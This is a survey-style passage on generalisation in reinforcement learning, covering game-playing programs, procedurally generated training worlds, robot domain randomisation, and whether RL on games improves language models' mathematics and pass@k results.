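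Researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs and compared their moves with a solver's in 60 self-play games per setting. In Connect Four, 79% of the moves were optimal, but every game contained a mistake. In Chomp, 61% were optimal on a 9 × 10 board and 47% on a 10 × 11 board, and every game on these boards began with a mistake. On square boards, the program played a winning move whenever one existed. A player can win square Chomp by leaving one row and one column of equal length and then copying the opponent's moves. Nobody knows a comparable method for rectangles.

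AlphaZero learns to value positions from the final results of games, so it labels a lost position as a win if the opponent misses the right reply and goes on to lose. This happened in 117 (14%) of the 814 lost positions that came up in the Connect Four games. In Chomp, it happened in 3% of lost positions on the smaller rectangular board and 4% on the larger. The program learns from these wrong labels and plays its next games accordingly, so self-play can introduce errors into its own training targets.

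The researchers also trained versions with an extra signal that pushed the network towards the solver's moves. On the 10 × 11 board, this version made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Perfect play may never lead to such positions, so a perfect record in full games did not show that the program could handle them.

It isn't clear how much of the poor play comes from wrong labels. With the solver's help, Connect Four play improved to 85% optimal moves, but the share of lost positions that ended in a win rose to 17%. On the smaller Chomp board, that share rose from 3% to 14%. Kong and colleagues conclude that label corruption does occur but does not fall steadily as play improves. They used three training runs per setting and did not vary the amount of search.

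### Language models on unfamiliar chess positions

Language models learn chess mostly from text, in which some positions appear very often and most never appear. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested how much this affects their play. They asked five models, the newest from February 2026, for the best move in 1,500 positions. Of these, 500 were openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 were reached by ten random moves on each side, and 500 were made by scattering pieces over the board.

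At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash suggested illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the randomly played positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Some of Claude's failures were answers that exceeded a length limit, but without those its figure for the scattered positions is still 54.3%. Move quality also fell from the openings to the randomly played positions to the scattered ones. This decline is harder to interpret because good moves may be harder to find in strange positions, whereas the rules are the same in every position.

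However, the player to move is also in check in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check must get out of it at once. Between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in scattered positions, depending on the model, came when the player was in check. Leaving out the positions with check shrinks the effect but does not remove it. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rises from 32.7% in randomly played positions to 51.7% in scattered ones.

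More reasoning greatly reduced illegal moves. When GPT-5 gave its moves as start and target squares, its illegal moves in scattered positions fell from 65% with minimal reasoning to 12.4% with moderate reasoning, and it made none in the other two sets. The legality results fit poorly with Pleiss and colleagues' claim that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, which they base on the relative improvement per token being smallest in the least familiar positions. Memorised games should be of little use in scattered positions, yet with moderate reasoning fewer than 1% of GPT-5's moves were illegal in those without a check. Nearly all its remaining errors involved check.

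The study did not test people on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novice and expert chess players had to detect double checks, with the pieces shown as either the usual symbols or letters. Both groups were slower with letters, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

### Rare positions and human blind spots

In Go, such positions hardly ever arise in normal play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

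KataGo also remains extremely strong in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the deciding game as a calm contest for territory and quotes Shin as unsure he could win consistently even with that advantage. Pelrine had used the ring attack to beat an earlier KataGo-based program after giving it a nine-stone head start.

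How much a rare blunder matters therefore depends on the opponents. In the worked example, the program loses one game in a million to its blunder. If one opponent in a thousand learns to force the bad position, the program loses about one game in a thousand, even though it hasn't changed. The low failure rate in normal play is a good guide to future play only while the same positions keep coming up about as often.

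People have blind spots too. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that an unusual second move by KataGo unsettled Shin in the first game of the series. Shin thought the move was perhaps a one-point mistake, but it made a month of preparation useless. He lost that game, then won the next two. The ring attack makes KataGo lose a game that a beginner could have saved, and the same attack works again the next day because KataGo's weights stay fixed between games.

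This comparison may still make people look better than they are. The adversary found the ring by playing an enormous number of games against an opponent that never changed. Nobody can play that many games against a grandmaster who never changes, so nobody knows what such a search would find.

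## How many training worlds, and how varied

KataGo's developers added positions with rings to its training, but the resulting networks still lost games involving rings of other shapes. A broader approach is to train a system in many different worlds from the start, so that a habit that works in only one earns little reward. This approach was motivated partly by research on video games, where agents trained on one fixed game failed after small changes to it.

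### Altered versions of Breakout

Breakout is an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent on the standard game for 43 million frames, after which it scored 302. They then added shapes to the picture without changing how the ball, paddle or bricks behave, and tested the agent with no further training.

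| Added to the picture | Score on the altered images | Score on translated images |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle in a fixed place | 3 | 362 |
| A square that changes place | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

Retraining the agent on an altered game took at least as long as training a new one from random weights. With the added rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the retrained ones had difficulty passing 200 in the same time.

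For each altered game, Gamrian and Goldberg trained a separate network to redraw every frame in the style of the original, then passed the redrawn frames to the same agent. The agent scored at least 300 every time, with no change to its weights (last column of the table). It could therefore still play Breakout, but it could not interpret the screen correctly when extra shapes appeared.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, changed the layout instead, moving the paddle up by a few pixels. A standard deep RL agent then averaged 0.6 points. Their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4, compared with 36.3 on the standard game. It was given a list of the objects on the screen, but giving the deep RL agent similar information raised its average to only 11.1. The study does not report the deep RL agent's score on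 standard Breakout, so it is unknown how far the score fell. That agent also trained for only 200,000 frames, a small fraction of the number used to train Gamrian and Goldberg's agent.

### Moving the brick in a board game

A similar failure occurs in AlphaZero-style programs. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) uses a game in which two players try to get four in a row on a 7 × 7 grid with one square blocked by a brick. The first player can always force a win, wherever the brick is.

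They trained a program for up to two weeks with the brick always in the centre. Playing first, it won all 100 games against a strong conventional search program. When they moved the brick one square diagonally, it lost all 100, even with ten times as much search per move. These all-or-nothing scores suggest that the two programs kept playing much the same game, so each set of 100 games is weaker evidence than 100 different games would be.

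A broader test compared programs that had trained with the brick in one, two or three places. It covered all 49 brick positions, with ten games for each.

| Brick positions in training | Wins with 100 search steps per move | Wins with 1,000 search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

These totals include the training positions, which make up at most 3 of the 49. If the brick never moves during training, the program can do well without learning what a brick does in general. Training on two or three positions was enough for it to learn much of this. Extra search partly made up for the lack of variety, because search applies the rules to the actual board.

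### The generalisation gap in CoinRun

Video games have far more features to vary than the position of one brick, so researchers use procedural generation, in which a program makes new levels from random numbers. They can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the difference between the average returns:

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{training levels}} - J_{\text{unseen levels}}$$

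A large gap means that much of what the agent learned works only on the levels it practised. An agent with a gap of zero could still play badly, as long as it is equally bad on practised and new levels. The gap also measures only generalisation to new levels of the same game, so it would not predict the Breakout failures unless the generator sometimes drew extra lines across the background.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created the game CoinRun to measure this gap. The player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. Only the coin gives a reward, so the average return amounts to the share of levels completed. (Because the coin is always at the far right, an agent could learn simply to run right, which other researchers later tested by moving it.)

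The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, which came to about two million levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The table shows the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs, for two types of network.

| Training levels | Shallower network, training levels | Shallower network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
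|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 percentage points. The deeper network's gap fell below 2 points at 4,000 levels, and the shallower network's did so at 16,000. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the shallower network's gap narrowed by 31 points, but 10 of those came from doing worse on the training levels, so the smaller gap overstates how much it improved.

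The number of levels needed also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues tested agents in random mazes, where the agent sees only a small area around itself and has to remember where it has been. The gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 training mazes, and it disappeared with 128,000.

Other changes to training can narrow the gap without adding levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles helped, as did penalising large weights. Making the agent take some random actions during training helped more than either. One likely reason is that random actions disrupt any sequence of moves the agent has memorised.

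### Sixteen games in Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games. The first is CoinRun, a simple game, and the others include mazes, a space shooter and a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

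Another experiment imitated the usual way of training on Atari games. The agent always played the levels in the same order and restarted from the first whenever it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but its performance when the researchers put the levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A rising training score on a fixed sequence of levels can therefore be a very misleading measure of general skill at the game.

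Variety can also make the training levels easier to learn. In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, agents trained on more levels scored better even on the levels they had practised. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels teach skills needed on the harder ones. In eight of the games, they also trained agents on a single hard level, chosen so that random play would almost never reach a reward. After 200 million steps, these agents still earned no reward.

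### Uncertainty about which world this is

These results could be ordinary overfitting, in which a network fits chance details of its training examples. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that RL has a further problem, because the best policy for the training levels may be the wrong kind of policy for new ones.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are. With enough practice on a limited number of zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

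The map contains everything the robot needs, so in that sense nothing is hidden. The robot is uncertain because the maps it has seen are consistent with many different rules for reading maps. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the evidence from the training levels, and $M$ a complete description of a game that fits this evidence, including how its unseen levels work. If each such game has probability $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$, a policy $\pi$ has an expected return in a new level of

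$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\,[J_M(\pi)]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its average return in game $M$. The best policy maximises this average over all the games that remain possible. Standard RL instead finds the best policy for a game that consists only of the training levels.

The two policies can be very different. Whatever the rule for reading maps is, a robot that knew it would do better to use the map. Looking through the windows can therefore be the best policy for a robot that doesn't know which possible world it is in, even though it isn't the best policy in any one of them.

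A guessing game shows how much this can cost. The agent sees a picture and has to name what is in it. Each wrong guess costs 1 point, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a coat. The best policy for pictures with known labels names the same correct label every time, so an agent that has learned such a policy will keep saying "shirt". In 40% of cases it never finishes. An agent that switches to "coat" after a wrong guess always finishes, and the average number of guesses it needs is

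$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of wrong guesses has a return of −100. The agent that repeats itself therefore has an expected return of −40, compared with −0.4 for the one that switches.

An agent that can't remember its previous guess can't switch, so its best strategy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4. It then says "shirt" about 55% of the time and needs 1.98 guesses on average. This may be one reason random actions helped in CoinRun. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness indiscriminately can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be.

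In a version of this game with images of clothing, the trained agent either named a new image correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. A modified agent that ruled out its wrong guesses did just as well on the training images and better on new ones. Training did not favor the modified agent, because the first guess was already right on familiar images.

Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a training method that trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each policy for differing from the group. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. The researchers tested the method on new levels of four Procgen games chosen for their large gaps between training and test performance. It did better than standard RL in three games and about equally well in the fourth. In the Maze game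 with only 50 training levels, standard training made the agent worse on new mazes than it was before training, and the new method avoided this. Four policies represent only a few of the worlds that fit the evidence, and the researchers call the method a crude approximation.

This argument suggests that training on more levels would help because it leaves fewer possible worlds, and that memory would help because it lets the agent learn during a test which of those worlds it is in.

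### Domain randomisation and the robot hand

Training a robot in simulation involves a similar uncertainty, because nobody can simulate the real world exactly. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties, such as friction or the look of surfaces, so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions. Researchers hope the real world will then be close enough to conditions the policy was trained on.

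Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used this approach at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They trained their networks entirely in simulation, then used them to control a real five-fingered hand, which they showed solving a Rubik's cube. An existing program worked out which faces to turn. The policy network had to turn the top face by 90 degrees, or flip the cube to bring another face to the top, without dropping it. A standard competition scramble takes around 20 moves, so the hand has to do this many times in a row.

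Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of simulated worlds during training and makes the task steadily harder. The policy network also had a memory, so although its weights stayed fixed on the real robot, its internal state changed as the hand moved the cube. They found clear signs that the network was using this changing state to learn during the test, which they attribute to training a network with memory on an ever wider range of worlds. No single fixed way of moving the fingers would suit every simulated world, so the network did better by using recent experience to work out how the current one behaved. This is the memory-based remedy that Ghosh and colleagues' argument suggests.

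Even with randomisation, Akkaya and colleagues still needed an accurate simulator. When they sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the joints moved visibly differently. They added simulated tendons and pulleys and adjusted the model to match the recordings, which improved performance significantly. In some tests, they also used a cube with built-in sensors so that errors in reading its faces from camera images would not affect the results.

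### Levels chosen by regret

Random variation can waste training on worlds that teach the agent little. If a program places blocks at random on a grid, for example, they will rarely line up into the walls of a maze. Another approach is to train a second network to design levels in which the agent scores as badly as possible, but that network can make the level impossible by walling off the goal.

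Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED that avoids both problems by adding a third network. The protagonist is the agent they want to train. The antagonist is another agent, which attempts the same levels. A designer network sets the levels' adjustable features, $\theta$, such as the positions of blocks. Its reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how much better the protagonist could have done:

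$$\text{regret} = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $U^{\theta}(\pi^A)$ and $U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$ are the returns of the antagonist and the protagonist in the level. If reaching the goal is worth 1, and the antagonist reaches it 90% of the time and the protagonist 20%, the regret is 0.7. In an impossible maze both agents score 0, and in a trivial one both score 1, so the regret is zero in both. The designer therefore earns the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't solve yet. Once the protagonist masters those mazes, they no longer earn the designer any reward, so the designer has to find harder ones.

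Both agents try each level several times, and Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average to reduce noise. They also prove that, in the ideal version of the method, minimising the largest regret finds a policy that succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success and failure are clearly distinct. Training on levels chosen at random, or chosen to make the agent score badly, does not guarantee this.

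In practice, the regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. The proof also doesn't guarantee that three networks learning at the same time will reach the ideal solution.

In the original experiments, PAIRED agents did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed environments than agents trained on random or worst-case levels. But *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) treats two rival methods, PLR⊥ and ACCEL, as the state of the art. Both reuse levels from earlier in training. The study made several changes to PAIRED, including rewarding the designer and both agents for less predictable behaviour. With these changes, PAIRED performed comparably to the rival methods in mazes, simulated car racing and a two-legged walking task.

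### Generated task universes

A generator can vary the agent's tasks as well as its surroundings. DeepMind's XLand, introduced in 2021, is a large environment of this kind. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) recount in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* that agents trained on a broad range of XLand games could play new games built from the same parts without further training. AdA, an agent from 2023, showed that training on a broad range of tasks can also produce in-context learning. The agent adapts to a new task using what it has just observed, while its weights stay fixed, much as the robot hand did.

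Tan and Motani note that training an agent in XLand takes billions of steps, whereas their brick game needs hundreds of rounds of thousands of steps. XLand's held-out test games share their basic parts with the training games, so success on them shows that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts but doesn't demonstrate far transfer.

To find out which kind of variety helps, researchers need to change one at a time. Seth and colleagues built Banyan for this purpose. In Banyan, the agent moves around a grid, picks up objects and combines or transforms them until it has made a goal object. Each task has three parts that the researchers can vary separately:

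- the layout of the walls and objects,
- the shape of the recipe, meaning which steps depend on which others,
- the particular objects that the recipe uses.

The agent sees the grid and a description of the goal object but not the recipe. The rules for combining objects are the same in every task, so the agent can learn and reuse them. It earns +1 for making the goal object and −1 for merging two objects that the recipe doesn't combine, which destroys something the agent needs.

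In the first experiments, the agent trained on one set of tasks, then switched to a new set and kept learning. When the first set had little variety, the success rate dropped sharply at the switch. Increasing any of the three kinds of variety shrank the drop towards zero. New recipe shapes are the hardest test, since the agent has to carry out the steps in a different order. Of the three kinds of variety, only more recipe shapes clearly improved the agent's performance on the first set after it trained on the second.

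### When more variety hinders later learning

A longer experiment by Seth and colleagues had a less encouraging result. They gave the agent ten sets of tasks in succession, varying the number of layouts and recipe shapes in each set together.

With 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes per set, the agent kept improving, from a success rate of about 69% at the end of the first set to 94% at the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, which gives up to 65,536 combinations, it started better, at about 77%, but reached only 81% by the end of the tenth. The final success rate fell steadily as the researchers increased the variety beyond 16 of each.

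The agent trained with the most variety kept learning. At the end of the experiment, the researchers retested it on the first set of tasks, which it had not practised since first training on them. Its success rate had risen from 77% to 93%. Seth and colleagues conclude that later training kept improving the skills that all the sets share but did less to adapt the network to each new set. They suggest that a network's early experience may bias what it learns later, though they did not test this.

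They tried several remedies:

- larger networks,
- a transformer in place of the original memory network,
- continued practice on earlier tasks,
- a training method designed to keep networks able to learn,
- a separate output layer for each set of tasks.

None of the remedies restored steady improvement when the training worlds were highly varied. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics game in which the agent controls motors and thrusters to make two objects touch, so the plateau is less likely to be specific to Banyan or to one network design. However, most settings had only three training runs. Seth and colleagues also tried the remedies one at a time, so a combination might work.

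In Banyan, a moderate amount of variety worked best for an agent that has to keep changing its weights as its tasks change. This doesn't contradict the CoinRun and Procgen findings, because those researchers trained an agent once and then tested it with fixed weights.

### The indoor-training effect

Another kind of variety is noise, which makes the same action lead to different results. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found cases where agents performed better in a noisy world if they had trained without the noise than if they had trained with it. They named the effect after a tennis player who learns the basic strokes indoors, without wind.

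Researchers made small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with 60 variations in all. They added noise by altering the probabilities of moving between states, so that a game occasionally jumped to a state it could not normally reach. They trained one agent in the noisy game and another in the version without noise, for 1,000 games each, then tested both in the noisy game. They averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind.

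In several variations, the agent trained without noise scored higher. This also happened with a more meaningful change to Pac-Man, where agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against ghosts that could teleport than agents trained against the teleporting ghosts.

The effect seems to depend on whether both agents explore the same parts of the game. Bono and colleagues counted the state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried. On average, there were few such pairs where the agent trained without noise did better, and significantly more where it did worse. Training without noise can therefore help if it still covers the situations that the noisy game will produce.

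The comparison between these groups supports this explanation, but another analysis in the paper is hard to reconcile with it. Bono and colleagues report that the advantage of training without noise correlated positively with the share of pairs that only one agent tried. By their definitions, that would mean the advantage was larger when the agents explored different pairs.

The main experiments also used agents that store a separate value for each state and action in a table. In a game without noise, an action gives more consistent results, so an agent may need fewer attempts to estimate its value. With enough practice and suitable step sizes, such an agent should do at least as well by training in the noisy game itself. The benefit of training without noise may therefore come from learning faster when practice is limited. Bono and colleagues ran some tests with neural networks but leave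 open whether the conclusions extend to deep RL.

In CoinRun, by contrast, adding random actions to training improved performance on new levels. The results may differ because the CoinRun agents trained on only 500 levels, which they could memorise, and random actions make memorised moves less useful. The agents in the indoor-training experiments were tested on the same layout they trained on, so memorising it did them no harm.

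## Whether playing games teaches language models to reason elsewhere

Unlike the agents in CoinRun and Banyan, a language model is trained on a lot of mathematics before its RL training begins. Several research groups have used RL to train these models on simple games and then tested them on mathematics. The models' math scores rose, even though the games contain no mathematics problems.

The models in these experiments could already solve some of the test problems before game training, and the training raised the share they got right, usually measured on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a language model new ability or helps it use what it learned in pretraining.

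### Snake and rotated objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's open model that accepts images and text, on two games. In their version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board. The model sees a position, reasons in writing, and names the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and has to say whether the object has turned 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earns 1 point and the right format earns 0.1.

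After the model trained on 36,000 examples of each game, its average on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Its geometry average rose from 44.8% to 57.1%, and its average on questions, many of them arithmetic, about scenes of simple 3D objects rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Other groups trained the same starting model on reasoning problems, and their models scored as high as 83.4% on the scene questions, so the large gain there is not specific to games.

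The type of game seemed to matter. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. This fits the idea that each game exercises a skill that some mathematics problems also need.

However, the Snake prompts contained advice written by another language model, GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points with this advice and by 0.3 points without it. Most of Snake's small effect on mathematics therefore depended on advice that put some mathematics into the game, although the gain on the scenes hardly depended on it.

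### Self-play in three text games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used self-play in noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has a deck of three cards. A win earns +1 and a loss −1. Some positions at the table are better than others, so the researchers subtract the average result $b_{G,p}$ for that game $G$ and player $p$ from the reward $R_p$:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

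Each player's average score is subtracted from its result, so if the first player averages +0.3 in noughts and crosses, a win by the first player counts as 0.7 and a win by the second as 1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on other tests fell.

The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 game records from a larger Qwen model.

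| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, nearly the full gain. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

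The gains were large for the three base models, which had not been post-trained to follow instructions, and small for the two models that had. Game training may therefore produce some of the same improvements as ordinary post-training. The models were also small, and the results give little reason to expect a large effect on the strongest models.

### Rewarding reasoning that sounds transferable

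A model can win at poker by learning that a king usually wins, which is useless in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reinforce more general reasoning. They used the same three games and had GPT-4 mark the model's reasoning, then changed the training signal to

$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

Here $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract, structured and principled the reasoning is. The other mark, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent during the game. A win reached by listing cases and comparing expected values counts in full, while a win reached by relying on "kings usually win" counts for little. The formula treats losses the same way, so it barely penalizes a loss that came from game-specific reasoning.

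Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 65.8% to 76.0% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME. The AIME has 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to three more correct answers.

Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL with its published code. On the same eight benchmarks, their rerun raised the average from 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the gain Liu and colleagues reported, and one mathematics score fell below its starting value. Stratagem averaged 43.3, slightly below the 44.5 originally reported for SPIRAL. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of training or testing that neither group identified.

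Stratagem is also weaker evidence than SPIRAL that games alone teach transferable reasoning. GPT-4 is told to judge whether the reasoning would apply to mathematics and coding, and is given expected-value calculations as an example of good work. The reward therefore includes information about mathematical reasoning that isn't in the rules of poker.

### Random rewards and other controls

RL can raise a test score for reasons unrelated to the game. The model may learn to put its answer where the marking program reads it, or to finish within the length limit. Some earlier studies found that training with random labels improved mathematics scores.

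Xie and colleagues tested whether the gains from Snake depended on correct rewards by rewarding the model for matching randomly chosen moves. Its mathematics average was then 47.5%, slightly below the untrained model's, and its score on the scenes rose by only half a point, so correct rewards were necessary. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a similar check for training on a reasoning task with proofs. With the same data and training budget, rewarding only the answer's format left the average on other tests almost unchanged, and random rewards lowered it by 1.3 points.

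SPIRAL includes a less direct control that varies the opponent. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random, and training against fixed language models helped less than self-play. But better play still wins more often against a random opponent, so the reward in that test was not random.

These controls show that the content of the training matters, but not that a game is better than an equal amount of training on something else. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues made that comparison in *GlyphBench* (2026), using Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one copy on 100 game tasks, including mazes, dungeons and simplified arcade games, all drawn with text symbols. With the same optimisation settings, they trained a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They tested the copies on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a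 collection of automatically generated exercises in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

| Training | Correct answers on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The model trained on games scored only slightly higher than the one trained on mathematics, and its lead depends on how the test is run. It led when answers could run to about 32,000 tokens, but the mathematics-trained model did better with a limit of 2,000 or 8,000. The mathematics-trained model also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.7% compared with 74.2%), though this difference is within the margin of error.

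Part of the gain may come from shorter answers. The untrained model hit the length limit in 22.6% of its attempts and the game-trained model in 6.5%. This drop of 16 points is more than twice the gain in accuracy. Training on mathematics and programming also made the model hit the limit less often, so shorter answers don't explain why training on games worked better.

Game training did not measurably improve the score on competition mathematics, which was 78.6% before and 78.4% after. Two software engineering tests were also inconclusive. The comparison with mathematics was not quite equal, because the game tasks kept producing new situations while the 100 mathematics problems stayed the same. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each model only once, so another run could reverse a lead of 1.2 points.

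### What pass@k measures

Even a well-controlled gain leaves open whether the model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it. Researchers test this by giving it many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

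$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has three problems. Before training, the model solves A 30% of the time, B 2% of the time, and C never. The table shows two ways training could change these rates.

| | A | B | C | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 0% | 11% | 62% |
| More reliable on A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 33% |
| New ability on C | 60% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

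Pass@1 can't distinguish training that adds ability from training that only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Pass@k for large $k$ should rise if training adds ability. If training only improves reliability, it should stay about level, or fall if the model abandons approaches that occasionally worked. SPIRAL, Stratagem and *Play to Generalize* base their main claims on accuracy rather than on pass@k for large $k$, so they can't show which kind of improvement occurred.

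### Does RL add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL methods mostly make models more reliable. They compared models before and after RL on tasks with automatic checkers, such as mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when given many. The original models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The six RL methods they compared performed similarly. Imitating a stronger model, however, could add new patterns of reasoning.

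*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly after RL. Before RL, the model got them all wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. With random sampling, it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, and it solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

One reply is that RL needs more time. A 2025 study called *ProRL* reported that prolonged training increases the number of problems a model can solve with many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that a short run mostly taught the required answer format, but a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when format didn't count. This is a real improvement in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model had been unable to solve the extra problems even with many attempts.

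Another reply is that pass@k at such a large $k$ can credit a model with problems it can't solve, because some guesses will be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that the comparison can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

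Cheng and colleagues also tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. In most cases, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%.

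Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. In their mathematical model, the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more common and the others rarer. Pass@k depends mostly on problems that the language model solves about once in $k$ attempts, so it can rise or fall as the strategies for those problems become more or less common, even if the language model learns no new ones.

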